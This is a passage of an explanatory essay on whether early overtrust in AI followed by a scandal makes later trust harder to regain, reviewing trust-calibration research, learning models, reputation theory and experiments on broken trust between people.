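# Whether early overtrust in AI followed by scandal makes later trust harder to earn

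## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is people's willingness to depend on an AI system, on the company that makes it or on whoever checks it, even though any of these could let them down. Psychologists and engineers studied trust in automatic machinery long before chatbots existed, mostly among pilots and plant operators. Now that the general public uses AI, researchers ask similar questions about whole populations. One is whether people who trust AI too much while it is still unreliable, and then see a scandal, will be slower to trust later systems that deserve it. A scandal here is a widely publicised failure for which people blame someone.

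Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, has publicly raised a version of this worry. In *AI race 'raises risk of tech Hindenburg disaster'*, Sample (2026) reported his warning that firms were rushing out products before anyone fully understood their flaws, which could lead to a disaster that shatters confidence in AI. He compared this to the fire that destroyed the airship Hindenburg in 1937. The comparison shows how hard such claims are to check. Passenger airship travel ended with the Hindenburg, but long-distance aeroplanes were about to compete for the same passengers, so the fire may not be the whole explanation.

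The claim also matters to people who think about AI's long-run effects. Finnveden argues in *Project ideas* (2024) that good AI advice could help people judge the risks of AI itself, if they trust the advice as much as it deserves. Reputations take a long time to build, and an institution that starts early may keep a semi-permanent advantage. The claim about scandals applies the same idea to a bad early record, which might become a semi-permanent handicap. Finnveden leaves open whether people will trust AI too much by default or will judge it well without help.

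### Two histories of the same technology

The claim compares two histories in which AI starts out unreliable and becomes equally reliable by some later date. In the first, people trust the early systems more than their performance warrants, a scandal breaks, and developers then fix the fault. In the second, trust grows slowly as people watch the systems improve. The claim is true only if trust ends lower in the first history than in the second, or if it takes longer to recover to the level the AI deserves in the first than to grow to that level in the second.

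Most of the evidence offered for the claim lacks the comparison needed to test it. A poll that finds less trust after a scandal than before it compares people who overtrusted AI with their own past, when their trust was too high. A test would need to compare them with people who never overtrusted AI, who seldom exist in the real world.

*Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) reports an experiment in which 300 people classified pictures of shapes or animals with a simulated AI. The AI was right 80% of the time in the first ten trials, 20% in the next ten and 80% in the last ten. Average trust, on a seven-point scale, fell during the bad stretch from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals. Where the AI's accuracy returned without any apology or explanation, trust recovered only in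 part. This is consistent with the claim but doesn't establish it, because everyone went through the same sequence and no group saw the AI climb steadily to 80%. Such a group might have ended with even less trust.

The data also provide weak evidence against the claim. Participants who trusted the AI more at the start trusted it more at the end, even after Pareek and colleagues controlled for participants' trust during the bad stretch and their general readiness to trust automation. The evidence is weak because the researchers did not assign anyone to start out more or less trusting, and early trust in an AI that is right 80% of the time is not necessarily overtrust.

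The slow history may also end badly, because its early systems are just as poor as those in the first history, and people know it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people come to rely on automatic systems, describes a study by Fox and Boehm-Davis in which an unreliable start left trust and reliance lower even after reliability improved. Trust held up better when reliability began high and then declined. But the review also cites work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people who expected perfect automation stopped using it once they found that it made mistakes. So both high early expectations and an honest view of a bad early product can do damage, and which effect is larger is an empirical question.

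The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of overtrust from the effect of the scandal. Separating them would require a third group of people who had an accurate view of the early systems and then lived through the same scandal. If their trust recovered no faster than that of the people who had overtrusted, the scandal would be the cause of the damage, and persuading people to be more careful at the outset would not protect later trust. Overtrust could still matter indirectly, because people who depend on a system where they shouldn't make a serious failure more likely.

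### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trusting a system is different from relying on it. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, such as switching on the autopilot or following advice. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to engage it, or doubt it but use it anyway because they lack confidence in doing the job by hand.

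In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Many later researchers adopted this definition. They also point out that people can cooperate without trust. An employee may work smoothly with a colleague they distrust because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. Similarly, if an employer requires staff to use a chatbot, reliance can rise while trust falls. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) warns against inferring from use alone that people's reliance is appropriate, since that also depends on how good the system is.

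Trust is calibrated when it matches a system's real capability, and overtrust is trust that exceeds that capability. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation malfunctioned and whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. People can also trust a system too little. Some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. Calibration can change over time because trust and trustworthiness both do, as Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues (2025) stress in *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems*.

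Lee and See make two finer distinctions that matter for the claim. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large improvement in the system produces only a small increase in trust. Temporal specificity is how promptly trust follows changes in capability. A public with poor temporal specificity would be slow to notice that early AI was bad and that it later became good. It would overtrust first and undertrust later even without a scandal, and an observer could easily mistake this lag for the effect of a scandal.

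### When a fall in trust is a correction

Suppose that an early system answers 80 questions in 100 correctly and people act as if it answered 95. After a scandal, they act as if it answered 80. Trust has fallen sharply, but no one except perhaps the seller is worse off. If trust falls to 60 instead, people start to turn down useful help. If a later system answers 95 correctly and people still act as if it answered 60, they show the lasting distrust that the claim predicts, although all three cases would look much the same in a headline about collapsing confidence.

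Much public discussion treats more trust in AI as better without asking whether the systems deserve it. ECPR's *Worthy of Trust?* (2025) criticises advice on raising citizens' trust in AI for often doing this. It is the abstract for a panel that Martino Maggetti and Madalina Busuioc organised at a political science conference.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes warranted from unwarranted trust. It defines a system as trustworthy if it can keep to a stated "contract", such as making correct predictions or not discriminating by race. Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. If a user trusts a model because of its attractive interface, the trust is unwarranted, even if the model happens to be good. Researchers can test for warranted trust by measuring trust, changing how trustworthy the system really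 is, and measuring trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

Distrust is likewise warranted when the system's inability to keep the contract causes it, and Jacovi and Miller regard warranted distrust as desirable. They use the word more narrowly than Lee and See, who apply it to any trust that falls short of the system's capability. For Jacovi and Miller, distrusting a system means believing that it may fail you and refusing to depend on it for that reason. The narrower sense suits the aftermath of a scandal better, because a person who has never heard of a product lacks trust in it without distrusting it.

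The causal definition is awkward when a company has fixed its system but outsiders cannot see the fix. Their continuing distrust counts as unwarranted because no present defect causes it, yet it may be entirely reasonable on the evidence they have. Anyone who calls the public irrational after a scandal needs to show that people received good evidence of the repair and ignored it.

### Grounds for trust, and whom people trust

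Mayer and colleagues say trustworthiness depends on ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a person may have it in only some domains. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is keeping to principles that person finds acceptable, which includes matching words with deeds. A perceived lack of any one of the three can undermine trust.

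These grounds fit a company or a regulator more easily than a machine. Mitja Kara of the Technical University of Munich says that a machine can fail but cannot betray anyone. A chatbot's wrong answer is a competence failure, meaning a lack of ability. If its maker knew about the fault and hid it, that is an integrity failure, which a better chatbot does not fix. When the two-histories comparison is about companies, they must therefore end up equally honest in both histories, as well as selling equally good products. Otherwise the company in the first history may deserve the lower trust.

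Flanders and Nungsari (2026) write in *Conditional Values*, an analysis of attitudes to AI in 24 countries, that trust in an AI system's competence, trust in technology companies and trust in government regulators are not interchangeable. Surveys can measure them separately. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured trust in the technology with questions about chatbots, language models, robots and game-playing AI, and trust in the industry with questions such as whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits. A person could easily answer the two sets differently.

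Low trust in one object can even raise trust in another. Flanders and Nungsari cite work by Molina and Sundar on content moderation in which distrust of humans sometimes increased trust in AI. The choice of object also has political consequences. Angel (2026), in *The Legal Life of Trust*, objects that calling trustworthiness a property of the AI system draws attention away from the corporation behind it and its power over users. Lahusen, Maggetti and Slavkovik (2024), in *Trust, trustworthiness and AI governance*, want governance to address machines, humans and institutions together. That is sensible as policy, but evidence about trust in one of them is not evidence about trust in the others.

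Trust in overseers needs careful definition because "AI oversight" has two meanings. It usually means people checking AI, such as a regulator, an outside evaluator or a team inside the company. It can also mean AI doing the checking, as in research on scalable oversight, where AI systems help people judge work they could not easily judge alone. A scandal might push trust in the two in opposite directions, because someone who concludes that AI is unreliable has reason to want more human inspectors and to reject an AI inspector, however good its record.

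### A drop, a delay and a permanent loss

Claims that a scandal "destroyed trust" run together outcomes that call for different evidence. Some experiments on automation suggest a simple way to keep them apart. Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation describes how operators' trust changed over time after faults in a simulated plant, with the largest effect at once and a residue that fades. Applied to recovery after a repair, an equation of that kind gives

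trust at time *t* = *L* − (*L* − *F*) × e^(−*t*/*τ*)

where *F* is the level to which trust has fallen, *L* is the level at which it finally settles and *τ* sets how long the recovery takes. A sharp drop means a low *F*. A slow recovery means a large *τ*. A permanent loss means that *L* itself is lower than it would have been without the scandal. The claim concerns *τ* and *L*, and news coverage is nearly always about *F*. Whether a whole public recovers along so smooth a curve is doubtful, but the three quantities remain distinct even if it does not.

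A slow recovery of trust is hard to distinguish from a permanent loss because studies follow people for a limited time. Participants in the experiment by Pareek and colleagues typically took 14 minutes, so the missing trust might have returned if the experiment had run longer. But Lee and See cite work in which trust did not recover fully after a machine became more reliable, and they suggest that operators who had switched to manual control could no longer see how well the machine was working.

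### What each kind of evidence can settle

A formal model can show that lasting distrust follows from stated assumptions about how people learn, but not that real people learn that way. Many models of AI governance cannot represent the claim because, according to *Trust or Check?* (2026), they treat trust as a single decision to adopt AI and don't allow it to rise, break and recover.

Experiments come closest to the two-histories test because researchers can randomly assign people to different histories, but they are less realistic. Irlenbusch notes that laboratory and online studies identify causes clearly but may not carry over to ordinary life, while results from field experiments may depend on the particular population and task. Jacovi and Miller argue that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure trust at all, because they have nothing to lose. Experiments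 on trust between people can include deceit and broken promises, which matter a great deal in scandals, but people may not respond to a machine as they would to a person.

Past scandals in medicine, nuclear power and self-driving cars have the real stakes and long time spans that experiments lack. But each happened only once, so researchers cannot observe what would have happened without it and have to compare against groups or places it affected less. The institutions involved may also have continued to deserve distrust. Repeated surveys are good at showing whether stated trust changed and for how long, but the answers rarely reveal how reliable respondents think AI is, let alone how reliable it actually was at the time. A trend in stated trust therefore cannot by itself establish that the public ever overtrusted AI. Research on official assurances and warnings that proved wrong is most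 directly relevant to trust in overseers, whose word people usually have to take because they cannot check it.

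## Models of how distrust can outlast its cause

In the simplest formal model of trust, a user keeps a tally of how often a system has worked and failed. Statisticians write the tally as a Beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), where *a* counts successes and *b* counts failures. The user's estimate of the system's reliability is *a*/(*a* + *b*). People form expectations before they first use a system, so the tally starts above zero. Someone who starts at Beta(9, 1) behaves as if they had seen nine successes and one failure, which gives an estimate of 0.90.

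Suppose the system actually works only half the time. After ten uses with five failures, the user's belief is Beta(14, 6), which gives an estimate of 0.70. If the job needs a system that works at least 75% of the time, the user stops using it. The developer then fixes the fault completely. Four successes in a row would raise the estimate to 0.75, but someone who has quit doesn't see them, so their estimate stays at 0.70 for as long as they stay away.

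The initial overtrust isn't what makes trust harder to rebuild in this example, though the example resembles the claim about overtrust. A cautious user who starts at Beta(6, 4), an estimate of 0.60, and sees the same ten results ends at Beta(11, 9), or 0.55. That user would need 16 successes to reach 0.75. If two people hold their expectations equally firmly and have the same experience, the one who started out more trusting always ends up more trusting. Pareek and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiment with the shape and animal pictures.

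The comparison changes if the two people have different experiences. A user whose estimate is 0.60 and who needs 0.75 has no reason to try the early system, so they may still be at Beta(6, 4) when the repaired version arrives. If an employer then makes both people use the repaired version and it always works, the early enthusiast gets back to 0.75 after four successes and the abstainer gets there after six. Both reach 0.80 after ten. After that the abstainer is ahead, reaching 0.90 after 30 successes while the enthusiast needs 40, because the enthusiast remembers five failures that the abstainer never saw. Early overtrust can therefore slow later trust by exposing people to more of the system's early failures. The effect is small in this example, and it disappears if cautious people hear about all the failures.

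People's beliefs change less smoothly than the tally does. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 trials, they learned whether the AI had been right and reported how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases the report didn't change, though some beliefs may have shifted too little for people to bother moving the slider. Reports were more likely to change when the result was further from what the person expected. That should help a repaired system regain trust, because a success surprises someone who expects failure. But these participants learned whether the AI was right even when they had ignored its answer, and outside an experiment people often don't.

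### Avoidance and the hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, coined the term "hot stove effect" for what happens when people avoid whatever has disappointed them. The term refers to Mark Twain's remark about a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and afterwards won't sit on a cold one either. People who overrate something discover their mistake because they keep trying it, while those who underrate it stay away and don't find out they were wrong. Denrell and March showed that learning by repeating past successes is biased particularly against new and risky options.

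Distrust can last even when people don't avoid a source completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) considers a learner who takes two random payoffs from a source whose true average is zero. If the two average above zero, the learner takes ten more, and otherwise only one more. A starting average of +1 shrinks to about +0.17, on average, after ten more payoffs, while a starting average of −1 shrinks only to −0.67 after one more. When the payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, the average final estimate is −0.141 and about 59% of learners end below zero, even though each simply averages the payoffs they saw.

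Most Bayesian learners, who give small samples less weight, also end up with beliefs that are too low, although Denrell proves that their beliefs are correct on average. In simulations where half the sources had a negative true average, between 53% and 58% of these learners came to believe that theirs did, depending on how noisy the payoffs were. The average is still correct because the pessimists, who have seen less, hold milder views and are balanced by a smaller number of more extreme optimists. The bias fades as people collect more observations.

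Denrell's learners sample a source that never changes, whereas developers keep improving their AI systems. This makes the problem worse for people who have quit, because even a low estimate that was accurate when they formed it can become too low as the system improves. They may still get new evidence through the people around them. *Hot Stove Effect*, an overview of this research, notes that people also encounter things they would otherwise avoid when their friends do them or their bosses insist. The overview also cites field evidence that bad experiences have lasting effects. Dittmar and Duchin found that executives who had worked at firms that filed for bankruptcy or suffered other financial shocks later took on less debt and invested less.

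If avoidance is the main cause of lasting distrust, distrust should persist among people who can easily do without AI and fade among those who keep seeing it work. Time alone would have no effect. A scandal would matter because it makes many people quit at once, including some whom the system had never failed. Overtrust itself would not matter much, and very confident users might even recover sooner, because they would keep using AI through the bad period and see it improve.

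Encouraging people to give up less quickly can also keep them using bad options. Denrell and March found that slower learning has this effect, although it also protects good options from early rejection. Users of an early AI system can't know whether it is a good option or a bad one.

### The greater weight of bad news

The tally above gives a failure the same weight as a success. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, let the weights differ. They fitted their model to data from 39 people who carried out a simulated surveillance mission with four drones and reported their trust after each of 100 trials. For most participants, a failure weighed more than a success, which matches earlier experiments reviewed in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021). If failures count double in the example above, the overtrusting user's trust falls to 0.56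 instead of 0.70 after the same ten uses, and it takes 19 successes instead of four to get back to 0.75.

Extra weight on failures also keeps trust below a system's real reliability in the long run, without any scandal. If a system succeeds a fraction *r* of the time, and each success has weight *w* and each failure weight *v*, the estimate eventually settles at

*rw* / (*rw* + (1 − *r*)*v*)

For a system that is right 90% of the time and a user who gives failures twice as much weight as successes, the formula gives 0.82. It doesn't include the user's starting expectation or the system's early record, so people with different histories end up with the same level of trust if they keep watching. Unequal weights can therefore explain a slow recovery, but not a permanent difference in trust between people with different histories. Guo and Yang assumed that the drones' reliability stayed constant,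 so their results don't show how people respond when a bad system becomes a good one. The model also doesn't explain why four of the participants almost always reported very low trust.

In 1993, the psychologist Paul Slovic made the best-known argument of this kind about institutions. He asked people how 45 pieces of news about a nuclear power plant would change their trust in its managers. Eiser and White (2006) reanalysed the answers in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*. On a scale from −7 to +7, bad news lowered trust by 4.73 on average and good news raised it by 3.07. Slovic called trust fragile and gave a plausible reason. An accident or a lie is a definite event, but it is hard to say how many good events make up a day of safe operation. The same is true of a day when a chatbot gives no dangerous advice.

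Slovic's critics object that people may believe news that fits what they already think. Many of Slovic's participants may already have disliked nuclear power. Eiser and White describe an experiment that placed the same kinds of good and bad events in either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed more favourably. Bad news had the larger effect for nuclear power, but good news had the larger effect for pharmaceuticals. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, likewise found that people's existing trust in the nuclear industry or the food supply mattered, as did whether the news was good or bad. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found Slovic's asymmetry again when they asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food, but a study of one controversial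 technology doesn't settle what happens with a popular one.

News about policies also affects trust differently from news about single events. In another of Eiser and White's studies, which used a scale from −3 to +3, a single bad event at a nuclear plant changed trust by 1.55 and a single good event by only 0.83. Good and bad policies had almost equal effects (1.69 and 1.68). A company recovering from a scandal might therefore gain more from adopting a safety policy than from publicising individual successes, if people believe it will keep to the policy.

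The critics' findings suggest that early overtrust could help or hurt later trust, depending on how bad the scandal is. People who think highly of AI should discount the first bad reports, which would protect later trust. But if a scandal is bad enough to turn them against AI, they should discount good news about the repaired system in the same way. Failures below some threshold would then do little lasting harm, while one above it would do a great deal. This is only a conjecture, because the studies asked people how single pieces of news would change their trust and did not follow them as news accumulated.

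Trust can recover even in a model with lasting damage built in. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2025) simulates partners whose reputation keeps some damage after a serious violation, which limits how far trust can rise. After 35 periods of steady cooperation, trust was at a median of 111% of its earlier level, with a range from 79% to 117%. The simulated partners keep dealing with each other, though, whereas an AI company's angry customers can leave.

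### Reputations that newcomers inherit

A scandal may also reduce trust in companies that had no part in it, including some that don't exist yet. The economist Jean Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) explains how a group's bad reputation could outlast everyone who earned it. It traces such stereotypes to the group's history rather than to any trait its members share. Customers in the model see each seller's own record imperfectly, so they also judge the seller by the group's past behavior. Some sellers are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest are opportunists who cheat when they gain from it.

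Tirole's 1993 working paper, an earlier version of the article, explains why honesty may never return after a brief temptation to cheat. Honesty is normally profitable because customers give the best contracts to sellers with clean records. Then, for a single period, cheating becomes so profitable that all the opportunists do it. The temptation disappears in the next period, but opportunists who have cheated once have already risked exposure, so they lose little by continuing. Customers know there are many such sellers and become wary even of those who appear clean. Newcomers face this suspicion from the start. If they expect it to last long enough, they do better by cheating for quick gains, and the next newcomers then inherit a bad reputation from them.

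Suspicion can clear slowly in Tirole's formula. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of sellers are always honest, 10% always cheat and 50% are opportunists. Each period, 90% of sellers stay in business. Customers have a 50% chance of discovering that a seller has ever cheated. Before the shock, they can be 94% sure that a seller with no known offence will deal honestly. One period after it, they can be only 62% sure, even if the newest opportunists all behave well. If all later opportunists also behaved well, the figure would not pass 80% until eight periods after the shock. A customer who insists on 80% would refuse even sellers with no known offence until then, and few opportunists may be willing to wait.

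Short crackdowns fail for the same reason. Honest behaviour has to last for a minimum number of periods before a clean record is good evidence of honesty again, and a campaign that ends sooner only postpones the cheating. Tirole presents this as an example, not a general law. If sellers come and go quickly enough, the old offenders leave the market before newcomers give up on honesty, and trust can recover.

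Early overtrust in AI could supply the initial temptation to cheat, because cutting corners is profitable when customers don't check what they buy. The distrust that follows in Tirole's model is warranted, since the newcomers really do cheat. Sellers' present behaviour sustains the distrust after the original event is over, so it would be a mistake to tell the public to get over such a scandal. The model fits leading AI developers imperfectly, because it assumes that customers can't tell a newcomer from an old offender, and everyone knows which of the big AI companies are new.

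*Trust or Check?* describes a similar trap. In its model, users choose how closely to monitor AI developers, and developers choose whether to pay for safety. The process can settle with users staying away and developers supplying unsafe AI, or with nearly everyone using unsafe AI, which is what lasting overtrust would look like. Safe AI becomes widely used when the penalty for unsafe behaviour exceeds the extra cost of safety and checking is still easy enough for users to do at least occasionally.

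If inherited reputation sustains distrust, the distrust should spread across an industry and affect newcomers as well as the company at fault. Eiser and White saw this on a small scale when one doctor's mistaken all-clear reduced people's trust in doctors generally, though by less than it reduced trust in that doctor. Better information about each company's record should weaken the effect, while an industry-wide campaign of good behaviour would have to last for some time before it helped.

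### Doubt about the source's honesty

Most people can't test whether an AI system is safe, so they have to rely on someone else's assurance. A scandal can make them distrust whoever gave that assurance, and the distrust can last even if the next system is much better. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect under simple assumptions.

Suppose that a new system has a 50% chance of being safe. Any maker will call a safe system safe. An honest maker calls an unsafe system safe 5% of the time, by mistake, and a dishonest maker always does. If people think there is an 80% chance that the maker is honest, they should expect an unsafe system to get a safety claim with probability 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.24. On hearing the claim, their belief that the system is safe should rise from 50% to

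0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24) = 81%

Suppose a scandal then breaks that is ten times as likely if the maker is dishonest as if it is honest. The odds that the maker is honest fall from 4 to 1 down to 0.4 to 1, or a probability of 29%. The maker would now call an unsafe system safe with probability 0.73, so the same safety claim raises belief that the system is safe only to 58%. The system hasn't changed and people are reasoning rationally, but they no longer learn much from what the maker tells them.

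A good product record does surprisingly little to repair this damage. Honest and dishonest makers both call safe systems safe, so when a system turns out to be as safe as its maker said, people learn nothing about whether that maker is honest. They would learn much more from a maker's warning that its own system is unsafe, because under these assumptions a dishonest maker never gives one. Real companies can fake candour, so one warning wouldn't prove honesty, but it should still be stronger evidence of it than another correct reassurance.

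The damage also depends on how much people rely on the maker's word. If independent evidence already makes a system 90% likely to be safe, the maker's claim raises belief to 97% before the scandal and 93% after it. The scandal therefore lowers belief by about five percentage points, compared with 23 in the original example. A trusted outside evaluator can also help. If the evaluator confirms the claim, and people are still 80% sure that the evaluator is honest, belief in the original example rises from 58% to 85%. This assumes that the evaluator reaches its judgement independently and that the scandal hasn't damaged its reputation too.

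Overtrust alone doesn't produce the claimed effect here either. Someone who began 95% sure of the maker's honesty would still be 66% sure after the same scandal, and so would believe a later safety claim more than the person who began at 80%. But two equally overtrusting publics could view the maker very differently after equally bad accidents, depending on where their overtrust came from. If people expected too much because the maker had assured them that the system was safe, its failure is evidence that the maker misled them. If they had ignored the maker's warning about the fault, the failure gives them little reason to doubt the maker's honesty.

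Eiser and White found some evidence that people react this way. They asked people how various events at a nuclear plant would affect their trust in its managers, and varied whether the managers had been open about each event. Trust fell heavily only when the managers had missed a danger and kept quiet about it. It fell much less when they publicly admitted that they had ignored corrosion that led to a toxic release. Experiments on deceit between people test more directly whether such damage lasts. If doubt about honesty is the main cause of lasting distrust, better technology should do little to restore belief in a company's safety claims, and distrust should be deepest where outsiders cannot check those claims independently.

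## Experiments on broken trust between people

Laboratory experiments can test whether deceit does lasting damage, because researchers control when a partner breaks trust and whether the partner lies about it. The partner is usually a computer program or an actor with a script, though participants think they are dealing with a real person. In two of the best-known experiments, the partner behaves perfectly after the breach, so any remaining distrust has lasted beyond the bad behaviour.

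### A breach at the start or after a good record

*Getting Off on the Wrong Foot* (Lount, Zhong and colleagues, 2008) used a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. A player earns most by defecting while the other cooperates, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Cooperating is therefore an act of trust, because it leaves a player open to exploitation.

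The researchers first had 138 students read a short text on the benefits of cooperation. The students' partner, a program, then either defected twice in a row (in the first two rounds, after five rounds of cooperation, or after ten) or never defected. It then cooperated for 30 rounds whatever the student did. The researchers announced when ten rounds remained, which made cooperation riskier because a player who defects near the end has little retaliation to fear. They repeated the design with another 108 students. The table gives the share of choices in the last ten rounds that were cooperative.

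| When the partner defected | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1 and 2 | 69% | 61% |
| Rounds 6 and 7 | 77% | 82% |
| Rounds 11 and 12 | 92% | 86% |
| Never | 88% | 83% |

Students whose partner defected at the outset never cooperated as much as students who saw no breach. Those who first saw ten cooperative rounds soon did, but their opinion of the partner recovered less well. In the first experiment, they rated the partner's trustworthiness at 5.07 out of 7, against 6.28 among students who saw no breach. In the last round, when retaliation was impossible, students who had experienced any breach cooperated slightly less often than the others, but the difference was significant only in a one-sided test that pooled both experiments.

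A late breach violates more trust, which was good reason to expect the opposite result. In an earlier experiment by Bottom and colleagues, people reacted more emotionally to a defection after 15 good rounds than to one after five, and they cooperated less afterwards. That experiment did not test a breach at the very start, which may be a special case. In the second experiment by Lount and colleagues, students' first impressions of their partner's character, not their anger, accounted for the harm done by a bad start.

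The finding that a bad start does the most damage doesn't directly test the claim about early overtrust, because the experiment doesn't compare trusting people with wary ones. The researchers left out students who defected in the first round, or just before or during the breach, so everyone in the analysis was cooperating when the partner let them down. They differed in what their trust was based on. Students who met the breach in round one had only goodwill and an encouraging text to go on, while others had seen ten rounds of good behaviour. If the result carries over to AI, a scandal should do more lasting harm to trust that comes from advertising than to trust that comes from months of good experience.

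*Trust, Cohesion, and Cooperation After Early Versus Late Trust Violations* (Kuwabara, Vogt and colleagues, 2014) comes closer to the missing comparison. It reports an experiment in the United States and in Japan, where people generally trust strangers less. Early breaches did more harm than late ones among Americans, but less among the Japanese. An earlier summary of the same research, *When Trust Backfires* (Vogt, Watabe and Komiya, 2014), also describes priming some participants to be more trusting and others less. The less trusting participants were more tolerant of an early defection and kept cooperating more readily, perhaps because they expected strangers to be cautious at first, but they were less tolerant of a late defection.

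That is fairly direct evidence that high initial trust can make an early breach worse, but it should be treated with some caution. The published article's abstract reports findings about differences between countries and between individuals, but none about the priming. Americans and Japanese also differ in many ways besides how much they trust strangers.

### Deceit and the limits of a promise

In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) separated the effect of bad behaviour from the effect of lying about it. In each of seven rounds, a participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner then decided how much to give back. The researchers controlled the partner, who gave back nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five. Half of the 262 participants received false messages before the first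 two rounds, promising them $12 if they passed.

The lies initially raised the share of participants who passed, by 35 percentage points in round two. By round three, the two groups passed equally rarely. The partner was reliable from then on, and passing recovered much more in the group that had heard no lies. By round six, the share who passed was 36 points lower in the group that had heard lies.

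The researchers fitted a curve much like the recovery equation given earlier, with a starting level, a speed and a final level. The curve levels off with about 89% of participants passing when there were no lies, and about 52% after lies. In that equation, deceit lowered *L* but did not change *F*. The final levels are extrapolated from a short game, so they don't establish that the loss is permanent, but the gap was still growing when the researchers announced the last round.

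Just before round three, some participants received a message in which the partner promised to return $9 every time. Among people who had heard no lies, the promise immediately raised passing by 58 points. By round six this advantage had shrunk to a statistically insignificant seven points, because participants who had received no promise had by then seen the partner behave well. Among people who had heard lies, the promise raised passing in round three by only about seven points. An apology made no detectable difference in either group. Schweitzer and colleagues note that the apology they tested offered no explanation or compensation and didn't mention the lies, so a better one might have worked.

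These participants could not be subject to the hot stove effect, because the researchers told them after every round what their partner had returned or, if they had kept their money, would have returned. Deceit therefore harmed trust even among people who saw all the evidence that their partner had reformed. Schweitzer and colleagues expect trust to recover less when people can stop observing their partner.

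False assurances raised trust, and their exposure then left it lower for a long time, which is close to the order of events in the claim. Another result suggests that the lies did the lasting damage, rather than the inflated trust. Participants who passed more in the early rounds, and so lost more, recovered faster than those who had been cautious. The researchers did not assign anyone to be trusting, so this may only reflect differences in personality, but it matches what Pareek and colleagues found when people worked with an unreliable AI. On this evidence, overtrust that a company creates by misleading people is dangerous mainly because they later discover that it misled them.

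A partner who stayed in the game would also have earned less by lying than by staying silent. Averaged over all versions of the later messages, a lying partner would have earned about $7 more than a silent one over the first two rounds and about $10 less over the next four. A partner who planned to leave after round two would have profited from lying, much like the short-lived sellers in Tirole's model.

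### Repairing competence and integrity failures

People can see a failure as dishonest or inept depending on what they believe caused it. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) showed 200 students a video of a job interview with a tax accountant. The recruiter said the accountant's references had reported that she filed a return understating a client's income. Some students heard that she hadn't known the tax rules (a competence failure), and others heard that she had done it on purpose (an integrity failure). She then either apologised and took responsibility or denied the accusation and blamed office politics.

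After the competence accusation, students rated her integrity at 5.32 out of 7 if she apologised and 4.27 if she denied it. After the integrity accusation, they rated it at 2.73 if she apologised and 4.39 if she denied it. Their willingness to hire her followed the same pattern. Neither response fully restored trust. In a pilot study with other students, average willingness to hire fell from about 5 before the accusation to 3.26 after a competence accusation and 2.00 after an integrity one. In the main experiment, the more effective response to each accusation brought it to about 4.5.

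Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to what people infer from a single act. Even a skilled accountant sometimes makes a mistake, so one error is weak evidence of incompetence, and a later success is good evidence of skill. People assume that only a dishonest accountant cheats, so one fraud is strong evidence of dishonesty. Later honest behavior does little to change that judgment, because dishonest people also behave well when it benefits them or when somebody is watching. An apology admits the act in both cases, but the admission is much more damaging after a fraud than after a mistake.

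The advice to deny integrity failures is risky because a denial may later be proved false. In a second experiment, 444 students read an official ruling after the interview that the accountant was guilty or innocent. When the ruling was guilty, an accountant who had made an honest error was rated 4.60 for integrity if she had apologised, but 2.62 if she had denied it. The lower rating was almost the same as the 2.63 given to an accountant who had deliberately falsified the return and admitted it. The false denial had turned a competence failure into an integrity failure. In the same way, a crash became a larger scandal for the self-driving car company Cruise when it withheld details from regulators.

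An accountant who had cheated deliberately lost no perceived integrity by first denying it, with a rating of 2.72 after she was ruled guilty. But students were less willing to hire her, at 2.82 compared with 4.07 if she had apologised. Kim and colleagues worry that the penalties for lying are too small to discourage people from denying real offences, especially when they might never be found out.

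The finding about competence also holds outside universities. Maliqi, Lalot and Quiamzade (2025), in *Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology*, showed 204 employees in Switzerland an interview with a candidate who had once sent a confidential email to a whole department. They trusted her more if she apologised (5.34 out of 7) than if she denied it (4.58). The employees then read good news about her dedication to a local volleyball club. This raised trust by about the same amount whether or not they already had a good impression of her, so the gap between the two groups remained. The researchers had expected the news to help her more among people with a good impression, as the work of Slovic's critics would suggest. The news did not make people more willing to give her an important task without supervision, perhaps because it was unrelated to her work.

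### Whether high trust cushions the blow

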